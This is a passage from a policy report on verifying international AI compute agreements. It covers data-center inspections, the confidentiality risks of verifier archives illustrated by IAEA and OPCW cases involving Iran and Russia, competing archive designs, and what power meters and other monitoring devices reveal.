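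Limits on inspectors can also accumulate after an agreement is in force. Iraq won restrictions on UNSCOM through successive negotiations, and *Disarming Iraq*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that these restrictions weakened the inspections. To guard against this, a data center agreement could set a minimum probability of catching a given violation and require anyone who proposes a new limit to show that inspections would still meet it.

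### A visit to count chips

Suppose a state declares a data center with 100,000 H100s, eight to a server, for a total of 12,500 servers. The agreement limits how many chips the state may have, but not what it uses them to compute.

A day's notice might ruin an inspection of a small data center but would be safe for a large one. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a 1,000-chip cluster has some 16 tonnes of servers, which a crew could probably load onto trucks within a day. Emptying a 100,000-chip site would mean moving 1,600 tonnes. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem by requiring the host to stop moving missiles out of a site within an hour of inspectors naming it. If inspectors were checking computations rather than chips, even an hour would be too long, since an operator can stop a program in seconds.

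The parties exchange lists of inspectors well in advance, and the host can reject a limited number of names. A team of ten, the maximum under the INF Treaty, would be enough. Sending different people each time would prevent any one inspector from learning the site's routine, but inspectors who have visited before are the most likely to notice a change such as a new wall.

The inspectors go from the entrance to the halls that hold chips by a route that avoids the control room, the guard posts, and the power and cooling plant. To check for hidden halls, they measure the outside of the building and compare the measurements with a floor plan that stays on site. The host must open or explain any unaccounted-for space large enough for a server rack.

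**Tools.** Inspectors leave their phones outside. The relay stations in Iraq are a good reason not to let the Verifier bring its own electronics, but the Verifier can't rely on a device the host has prepared either. One solution is for the host to supply several identical copies of each device. The inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. The device they use never leaves the site, so it can't carry information out, and a host that tampers with some of the copies risks the inspectors dismantling one of them. The host's staff take any photographs, and only of serial numbers.

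**Counting.** The team counts all the servers from the aisles and opens a random sample to see which chips are inside. If 1% of the servers did not match the declaration, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes per server, five pairs of inspectors would finish the sample in five hours. The operator would have to shut down those 300 servers, or 2.4% of the site, for part of the day.

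The host may want to cover some equipment, such as a customer's custom hardware. If the covers took up 5% of the space, they could conceal 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about 56 hours at the speed assumed earlier. But 5,000 running H100s would draw about seven megawatts, so a single measurement of the power going into the covered area would show whether that many could be running there, without revealing what the equipment was. It would not detect chips that were switched off, so the team would also need to look under a few covers at random or agree on some other test.

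The inspectors take away the count, the serial numbers in the sample and a list of anything that did not match. The host reads their notes before they leave, but they will still remember the rough size and position of the halls and how many guards they passed, which could help a saboteur. Daley argues that a site's security should not depend on trusting the inspectors. The host should therefore plan the route assuming that an enemy will learn about everything visible along it.

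Repeating all this every month at every site would require many inspectors, and each visit would give outsiders more information. Harack and colleagues propose inspecting a site thoroughly at the start, then returning only to check replaced hardware, respond to a challenge or make random spot checks. Seals and tags help make this possible. For example, a dab of glitter glue on a chip dries in a pattern that is extremely hard to copy, so an inspector can later compare it with a photograph to tell whether the chip is the same one.

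The limits on route and covers would be much easier to agree on if the building contained nothing else worth hiding. Like Scher and Thiergart, Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where they can, because people can learn secrets about advanced weapons and cutting-edge industrial equipment just by walking past them. They accept that some overlap may be unavoidable. Iraq's experience suggests that the staff should be kept separate too. Inspectors there had to investigate the organization that guarded the president. A state that put its AI chips in a separate building could still have that problem if its intelligence service ran the security there.

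## Records kept by the verifying body

A body that verified an AI agreement would keep a file on every data center, containing inspectors' notes and measurements, declarations, and monitoring data. An attacker who copied the archive would learn about all of the sites, not just those that a single bribed inspector had visited.

Combining the files also reveals information that no single file contains. Suppose a country declares 40 data centers, and each file records how full the site is and who maintains its cooling equipment. Someone planning to disrupt the whole country's computing would learn little from one file, but could learn from all 40 how much spare capacity the country has, and perhaps that one contractor has staff inside 30 of the sites.

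The archive is also a lasting risk, because some records stay useful to an attacker for years after an inspection. The table gives rough judgments of how long they stay useful.

| Record | Useful to an attacker for | Needed by the Verifier for |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | The life of the building | Each inspection |
| Number and type of chips | A year or two, until the next big delivery | Several years, to trace missing chips |
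| How full the site is each week | Days or weeks, for timing an attack | Until the Verifier has checked the figures |

The floor plan is the worst thing to keep centrally, since it stays accurate for a long time and the Verifier rarely needs it. Weekly figures are dangerous for a shorter time, but someone with many weeks of them could work out which sites do the most important work.

An employee can leak the verifying body's records, an outsider can steal them, or the body's own rules can require it to share them. All three have happened at the IAEA, whose most closely watched files are on Iran.

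### What the IAEA knew about Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. Natanz was the center of Iran's uranium enrichment program, Fordow was a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Isfahan had conversion plants and tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium.

The IAEA had Iran's safeguards declarations and the results of regular inspections, so it knew how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) were installed and running at each plant. According to the IAEA, inspectors verified more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, a few days before the bombing. Iran had defended itself by arguing, in a note that the IAEA circulated to its members, that the agency was fully monitoring its stockpile.

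The agency knew less about activities outside those plants. In 2022 Iran announced it was removing 27 of the agency's cameras (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). By May 2025 the agency had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, according to a summary of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Confidentiality rules cover all of this information. Scher and colleagues quote the standard safeguards agreement, which requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. The agency's statute forbids its staff to disclose such information, and Scher and colleagues say leakers face criminal penalties. Only agency staff who need a state's safeguards information for their work are supposed to see it.

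The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may give its governing board specific information about a state's compliance, and it sends the board a report on Iran every quarter. These reports have included the number of centrifuges at each plant and the size of the uranium stockpile. The agency also sends them to all member states, and the press then usually obtains them. Reuters and the Associated Press saw the November 2026 report on the day the agency circulated it. Iran Watch, a public website, hosts earlier reports, such as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which is still marked "For official use only".

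Israel and the United States are both members of the IAEA, so every three months both attackers received some of what inspectors had learned in Iran, without spying. The dispute is about whether they also got floor plans, inspection notes and other details that the agency does not share.

### Iran's accusation

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day. American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later, and the war ended after 12 days. Al-Monitor reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on February 28, 2026.

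Iranian officials have made two accusations that are easy to confuse. In one, former foreign minister Javad Zarif accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of writing a critical report that gave Israel a pretext. Grossi said it was "absolutely absurd" to think a report could enable an attack, according to The National (2025). That dispute is political and would exist even if the agency's files were perfectly secure.

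The second accusation is that the agency's secrets reached Israel. On June 28, 2025, the vice speaker of Iran's parliament said Iran had seen information about its sites in documents obtained from Israel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Grossi banned from Iran*. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated the charge in November 2026, saying Grossi was relaying information to Iran's enemies. The agency did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Grossi had earlier called such claims "lies" and pointed out that the locations of the bombed sites were public.

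Iran published some of the Israeli documents on June 12, 2025, the day before the first attack. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) reported that they did not appear to contain concrete evidence. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described them as mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the IAEA. Both outlets are Israeli and might play the documents down, but the evidence described in *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), from the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News, was not much stronger. It included the envoy's request for an urgent meeting with Grossi in May 2016, when Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and did not yet run the agency.

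Even an Israeli file full of facts about Natanz would not show where Israel got them. The file would be better evidence if it contained a detail that Iran had given only to the agency, ideally a mistake from one of Iran's declarations. Iran has not published such a match.

### What the attackers could learn for themselves

Israel and the United States had studied these sites for decades. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, and satellite pictures of it became public within months. American, British and French intelligence found Fordow before Iran declared it to the agency in September 2009, so their files on the plant are older than the agency's.

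After the 2025 strikes, the top US general, Dan Caine, described an officer who had studied Fordow since 2009, including its geology and how Iran dug it out. Caine did not list the officer's sources. In 2018 Israel took 55,000 pages and 55,000 digital files on Iran's nuclear program from a warehouse in Tehran, according to Iran International. The material included documents about Fordow dating from its construction.

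In the first hours of the 2025 attack, Israel also killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, some of them at home. The agency had no records of where Iranian generals were sleeping, so Israel clearly had excellent sources of its own inside Iran. That makes it less likely that Israel needed the agency's records.

One target may have been a plant the agency knew almost nothing about. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and inspectors were due to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. If so, the attackers could not have learned its location from the agency's files, though they may have hit the tunnels because of the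 uranium stored there.

Inspectors had checked the uranium only days before the attack, so its location was probably the most valuable recent information the agency held. The agency and Western governments nevertheless believe that much of the uranium survived, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. This could mean that the attackers did not know exactly where it was, or only that they could not reach it.

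The attackers did not need the agency's records to locate Natanz and Fordow, but the records might have given them details about the interiors, such as which halls were in use. No public evidence shows that Israel obtained such details from the agency, but outsiders cannot rule it out because any evidence would be in Israeli and American intelligence files.

### Osirak

Israel had attacked a safeguarded site before. On June 7, 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors had visited that January. Israel did not need the inspectors' notes to find the reactor, because the commercial contract for it was well known and Iranian aircraft had already bombed it in September 1980.

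After the attack, one of the agency's inspectors, an American named Roger Richter, resigned and revealed what he knew. He told a US Senate committee that safeguards could not be relied on to stop Iraq from making material for a bomb. Although Richter was giving a warning rather than choosing targets, the episode shows that a staff member may break the rules after deciding that they protect a dangerous state. An AI agency would probably employ people with equally strong views about what its member states were building.

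### Inspections since the strikes

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within days of the 2025 war. The agency withdrew its last inspectors on July 4 (The Algemeiner, *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on*, 2025). Iran also banned the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, from the country and said it would not let the agency install cameras at its nuclear sites.

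Grossi said an interim deal between Iran and the United States in June 2026 would allow inspectors into the enrichment sites, but an Iranian diplomat said they could come only after a final deal, according to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*. In September Iran called normal inspections during continuing attacks "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

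By November 19, 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that the accusation blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

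The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium enriched to this level, so by then it had missed about 17. It last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It cannot say where the material is now.

Iran's stated reasons for keeping inspectors out are mostly about American threats to bomb it again, but they include confidentiality. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that Iran, in a letter to the agency, complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and insisted that nobody disclose or misuse what the agency knows. Iran may also want to keep the uranium as a bargaining chip or as raw material for a weapon. Any of these motives would lead it to keep inspectors out, so its refusal is weak evidence that it believes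 its own accusation.

The accusation has been useful to Iran whether or not it is true. *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, warned that the strikes and Iran's criticism could weaken the agency's work in other countries too. An AI agency would be just as vulnerable to an accusation it could not disprove, especially if it kept a lot of detail that could have helped an attacker. It could defend itself much more easily if it could show that it had never held the information.

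### Break-ins

In a report of May 31, 2025, the agency cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed the agency's confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Grossi said this had happened some years earlier, JNS reported. Press accounts in 2022 described Iranian officials using the documents in the 2000s to prepare for inspectors' questions. This kind of theft helps a cheater more than an attacker, because it shows the cheater which of its activities have aroused suspicion. According to the same accounts, the theft came to light because copies were in the archive that Israel took from Tehran; without them, the agency might never have been able to prove it.

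Iran's haul of Israeli documents raised a similar concern. Grossi said the material seemed to refer to Soreq, an Israeli research center that the IAEA inspects, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. Iran's intelligence minister later claimed that the files held the coordinates of military sites, and that Iran had passed these to its missile units and hit some of the sites in the June war, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. The minister had reason to boast, and nothing suggests that the files came from the IAEA. Still, this is a rare case of a government openly saying it used stolen nuclear records to choose targets.

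The publicly known intrusions into the agency's own computers were less serious. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The agency said the details came from an old server it had already shut down. In 2013 it found malware on some computers that visitors used in Vienna, but said no safeguards data had been affected. In 2011 it had also looked into reports that Iranian officials had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops during visits.

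The best-documented attempt to hack a verifying body was against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention from its headquarters in The Hague. On April 13, 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in the parking lot of the hotel next door. Their rental car held equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The Dutch expelled them and made the case public in October. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip.

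The OPCW was then working on two cases that mattered to Russia, the nerve agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in England and an alleged chemical attack in Syria. The officers were probably looking for information about those cases rather than lists of chemical plants. Dutch officials said the officers also planned to travel to Switzerland, where a laboratory analyzed samples for the OPCW. An AI agency that sent its data to outside experts would have to protect each expert's computers as well as its own.

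No one is known to have obtained a set of site files through these intrusions. That is only mildly reassuring, because most thefts that become public either failed or were ones the thieves wanted people to know about.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets

Negotiators added a Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention because the chemical industry was worried about inspectors. The annex is the most detailed model available for an AI agreement.

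The annex limits the OPCW to collecting the minimum information it needs to do its job. The state that supplies information can designate it as confidential, and so can the director-general if releasing it could damage that state or the convention. The OPCW classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Staff see classified information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards.

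Two of the OPCW's storage rules would suit data centers especially well. If inspectors need photographs or plans only for visits to one facility, the documents can stay there under lock and key. The OPCW must also, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility it describes.

The first rule, like the IAEA's arrangement for sensitive design information, would keep floor plans out of the archive. The second would work less well for AI because large data centers are distinctive. If a country has only one site with 100,000 H100s, a file on "Facility 17" that gives the chip count still identifies the site. The agency could record the count only as a broad range, but then a few thousand missing chips would be harder to notice.

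If someone breaks the rules, the OPCW's director-general has to investigate and can discipline staff. In serious cases, the director-general can also waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW, but the OPCW is not liable for what its staff leak. These penalties may deter an employee tempted to sell a file, but they are of little use against a foreign intelligence officer or when nobody can identify the leaker.

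The annex also limits secrecy between governments by entitling member states to receive one another's declarations, so that they can judge compliance for themselves. The convention has 193 members, and each one that asks for a declaration creates another copy. Members must protect these copies according to their classification, but the OPCW has no practical way to make sure that they do.

### Three designs for an AI body

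Proposals for AI verification differ mainly in how much the central body would keep and who else would receive it.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty creates a Coalition Technical Body to run verification. Every 90 days, each party would send it an updated register of all clusters above 16 H100s, listing their locations, the type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. The parties would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. The technical body would have to pass everything it received or produced, including inspection results and monitoring data, to the United States and China, and the draft specifically forbids it to filter or withhold anything.

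Neither power is likely to trust an international staff to decide what it needs to know. If each power had all the data, it could do its own analysis, and a corrupt official could not hide a violation from both. The extra exposure might be tolerable for these two countries because each already watches the other closely.

Other countries would be at a disadvantage because they would give both powers a full register of their chips without an equivalent right to see what the powers had declared. The same draft would allow parties to use force against a state that was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The register would then give the two countries best able to carry out such an attack a list of targets, so a small country would have a strong reason to hide its chips.

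The draft also creates at least three copies of the archive. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has an independent 5% chance of being stolen each year. Over ten years, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, for a single copy, and 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, for at least one of three copies. A single breach would reveal every declared cluster in every member state and any chip shipments planned for the next two weeks.

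In Daley's plan, a joint US-Chinese secretariat would receive only chip inventories and specified records of chip use, and would keep them for a limited time.

A thief who broke into this secretariat would get the inventories, which show where the most chips are, and the recent reports on their use. Retention limits would greatly reduce the number of reports a thief could take. With weekly reporting, a secretariat that kept reports for 90 days would hold about 13 per site, compared with about 520 if it kept them for ten years.

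Daley warns that even narrow reports, if collected over time, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. The outage patterns would interest an attacker more. The secretariat could reduce the risk by asking only whether a site had stayed within its limit, but it would then have less information for identifying false reports.

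A Verifier might need training data and users' prompts to rerun part of a computation and check the result, but this material could include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover, the company that ran the computation, could store the data encrypted in the data owner's own country, or that large customers could keep their own logs. If nothing looked wrong, the company might delete the data after a few days.

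The company could also store just a sample of its records. It would send the Verifier only a hash of each record, which would expose any later change. The Verifier would choose some records at random without seeing them, and the company would keep those and delete the others. Suppose a company handles a million records a day and the Verifier chooses 1,000. If 0.5% of the records were false, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

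With this design, a thief who broke into the verifying body would get hashes, which are almost useless alone. To get the records themselves, the thief would have to break into each company, and would find only a few days' worth there. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing all the usage data would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so companies would have little reason to object to the expense.

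The proposal is meant to protect the contents of prompts and training data, not the buildings. But the parties could treat floor plans and detailed maintenance records in much the same way, keeping the originals at the site and only hashes in the archive.

If the verifying body keeps only hashes and the Prover keeps the records, the Prover could destroy the evidence and blame an accident such as a fire. The verifying body could not recover the records from the hashes. An attack on the data center could also destroy the records its owner needs to show that it complied. The parties could keep an encrypted backup in another country and split the key so that neither side could open it alone. They would also need to agree in advance to treat missing records as a violation if there is no backup.

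| Design | What the central body holds | What one breach of it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Everything, with copies in Washington and Beijing | Every declared cluster, inspection results and upcoming chip shipments |
| Daley | Chip inventories and recent reports on use | Which sites matter most and how they have been used lately |
| Baker and colleagues | Hashes of training and usage data | Almost nothing about that data |

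The last two designs would work well together. The Prover would keep the detailed records, and the secretariat would get short reports and delete them after a few months. The chip inventory would then be the most dangerous record in the archive. The secretariat could keep most of it hidden by using the kind of committed list that Philippe and colleagues proposed for North Korea, but it would then have to ask the Prover to open an entry each time it wanted to compare a report with the number of chips at a site.

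## Monitoring devices inside data centers

Inspectors leave after a day or two, but a site with 100,000 H100s could take less than three hours to complete a training run that the draft treaty bans. To catch such a run, a Verifier would need devices that keep measuring between visits. Their readings would show how the site operates from day to day. An attacker might also try to use the devices themselves, since they would be outside equipment installed in a sensitive building.

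### What each device records

| Device | What it records | Who would receive it | What an attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Movement at doors and around the chips | Inspectors who collect the recordings, or a remote monitoring center | Layout and guards' routines |
| Seal | Whether someone has opened a door or server | Inspectors, at the next visit | Almost nothing |
| Power meter | Electricity use by a chip, a rack or the whole site | The verifying body, as raw readings or as alarms | When the site is busy, idle or damaged |
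| Network tap | Data moving between chips, or in and out of the site | The verifying body, preferably as hashes | How busy the site is and which machines are faulty |
| Location function on a chip | How long the chip takes to answer a signal | The chipmaker or a government agency | The chip's rough location and whether it is on |

A device's placement matters as much as its type. A camera watching one rack door reveals far less than one covering a corridor. Baker and colleagues think small margins of error might require a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. A single meter on the cable that feeds the whole site would be the easiest to install and protect, and it would be located away from the chips.

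IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes location checks based on signal delays as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for enforcing export controls. The imprecision is an advantage for a state worried about missiles. But a chip that has lost power can't respond to a check, so if thousands of chips in one region stopped responding, that could show that an attack had worked.

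### How well do power readings reveal training?

During a large training run, the chips repeatedly compute for part of a second and then exchange results, and the site's power use dips during each exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a simulated data center to test whether one meter on the power supply could detect this cycle as its timing drifted.

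Other researchers have worked with real chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe on the same model of chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that nine types of Nvidia chip already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use.

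| Study | Readings per second | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | 97% accuracy | At least 98%, with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | All 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated site) | 2 or more | At least 96% of five-minute periods | At least 87% of runs, over a day |

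The studies measure success differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The disguise that chip-level detectors have the most trouble catching is mixing brief updates to a small part of a model into ordinary inference (running a finished model for users). Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught this only 48–88% of the time until they added a rule for detecting the dip in power during each update.

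Disguising training also slows it, by 28–69% for the four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried. The method that worked best against the simulated site meter hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but small-scale tests suggest that an operator using it would need 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

Kimpson's detector learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so nobody has to predict how a cheater will disguise training. But it can fail if the recordings it learns from include training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, and nothing showed that it had failed. An operator who knew when the Verifier was making the recording could deliberately run training at that time to cause the same failure.

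False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, though one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. A Verifier that followed up even a small fraction of those alarms would see much more of the site than the device was supposed to reveal. The simulated site meter would raise only about one false alarm per site every 1,000 days, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center.

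A power meter's accuracy also limits how much hidden computation it can rule out. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the computation that could be hidden at a given power reading. As a rough illustration, a 1% error at a 140-megawatt site is 1.4 megawatts, enough to run 1,000 H100s, which could complete a banned run in 12 days.

### What an attacker could learn from the same readings

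A verifier has to catch operators who are hiding something, but an attacker can learn a lot from the monitoring readings of an honest operator, who isn't trying to hide anything. The honest operator can't easily confuse the attacker by scrambling its power use, because that would look like cheating.

Suppose a site with a 140-megawatt supply reports its average power use every hour. For three months it draws a steady 135 megawatts, which suggests one long training run. Its power use then falls to an average of 80 megawatts, with a peak every evening, so it is probably serving customers and has much spare capacity. One night its power use drops to 20 megawatts and takes nine hours to recover. Anyone with these readings knows roughly when the site is least able to take on extra work and how long it needs to restart after a fault.

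Hourly averages are enough for all of this, but the simulated meter had to take at least two readings a second to detect training reliably. Averaging the readings over an hour would therefore remove the signal the Verifier needs while leaving most of what an attacker wants.

Even a single figure for peak power might help show whether a site is used for training or inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of the equipment's maximum power unused at its peak, while inference left about 21%. The figure would be less informative for a site that did both.

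Satellite images can link the readings to a particular building. If images show workers fitting out a new hall, and the site's power use rises by 40 megawatts the next month, the hall probably holds the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s. Even if a treaty required the state to declare only the total for the site, the readings and images together would reveal how its chips are distributed. Daley would add data on hiring, publications and supply-chain movements, and thinks the combination could show how much computing power a state could mobilize in a crisis.

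Network taps inside a cluster could reveal its faults. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's networking equipment for large training clusters, reports that network measurements alone expose many kinds of problems with individual machines, because one slow machine makes all the others wait. Operators need this information to make repairs, but a saboteur could use it to learn how well a site copes when something breaks.

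### When the device is the way in

Iran has already suggested that saboteurs used verification equipment against it. After an apparent attack in June 2021 on a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras there. Iran suggested that a foreign power had hacked the cameras to carry out the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called this "absurd" and said nobody could tamper with the cameras.

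In December the IAEA and Iran agreed on replacement cameras (IAEA, 2021). Iran said it would first examine one of them in front of its security and judicial officials, SpaceWar reported.

No public evidence supports Iran's suggestion. The suggestion also gave Iran an excuse to keep the agency out while outsiders wondered whether it was diverting equipment from the workshop. But a host has some reason to doubt Grossi's assurance. If Gellman's sources were right, American technicians hid antennas in the relay stations for UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq.

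Baker and colleagues warn that sensors and taps could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The risk depends on how the device connects to the site. A probe clamped around a cable can measure the current but has no obvious way to interrupt it. A device that carries all of a site's network traffic could cut the site off, whether by design or because it broke.

Remote access makes this worse. If the Verifier can send new software to its devices over a network, anyone who breaks into the Verifier's systems may be able to do the same, perhaps at every site at once.

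The most dangerous function a monitoring device could have would be the ability to switch chips off. Under some proposals, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a message confirming that its owner was complying. This would limit what a violator could do with a secret data center, but it could also let a rival disable a country's AI without a physical attack. In a milder version that Baker and colleagues describe, the Prover's own chips would issue the permissions and the Verifier would only watch. An attacker could still sabotage the chips that issued the permissions, so the Prover would want backups somewhere very secure.

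The security record of chips is discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite a report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers typically can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### China's questions about Nvidia

In July 2025 a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its AI chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that there were any, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

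NVIDIA's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues against adding such features. It compares a built-in off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could have allowed tampering.

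The argument against off switches is strong, because any flaw in the switch would be present in every chip that had one. The argument is less persuasive against location checks, which don't need to stop the chip. Nvidia itself supports monitoring software that customers know about and have agreed to.

A buyer would have to examine a chip's design and then confirm that the manufactured chip matched it, because a denial isn't proof that there is no backdoor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to check chips, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. China's suspicion also had some basis in American policy. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking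 of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Two months before the summons, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies and location checks based on signal delay as ways to comply. None of these would switch a chip off, but the draft also lets the commerce secretary approve other methods.

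The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). As of July, it was due to be added to the Senate's annual defense bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, posted by Senator Banks's office). Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and the final text was due in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

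The US semiconductor industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia, a member of the group, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check a chip's location. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Only physical inspections and measuring signal delays were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than measuring signal delays. However, measuring signal delays requires a function on the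 chip that answers messages from outside.

### Missile tests and nuclear cameras

Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged a kind of monitoring data called telemetry, the performance measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. The treaty generally banned encrypting or jamming these broadcasts and required each side to give the other tapes of them after the test. The data helped analysts work out how much a missile could carry. New START reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year and let the side that conducted the launches choose which to share.

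The exchange of missile telemetry under New START shows that rivals will share sensitive performance data when both have to do it. But the telemetry came from tests at times each side chose. It did not show whether missiles on duty were ready to fire, whereas continuous readings from a data center describe the working site. A closer equivalent would be an agreed test in which the operator ran declared workloads and gave the Verifier a recording, as Kimpson's method requires. Letting the host choose what to share, as in New START, would be a mistake because a cheater would share only data from weeks when it had complied.

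The IAEA's cameras are a better model for continuous monitoring, but the agency's experience in Iran shows the risk of delayed access to their recordings. From February 2021 the cameras kept recording, but Iran would hand over the data only if the 2015 nuclear deal was restored, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. The deal was never restored, and the lack of data is one reason the agency later lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

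Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. This doesn't show that remote monitoring is safer for the host, since the difference may only reflect the work the institutions had to do. The IAEA, for example, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and visiting them constantly would be impractical.

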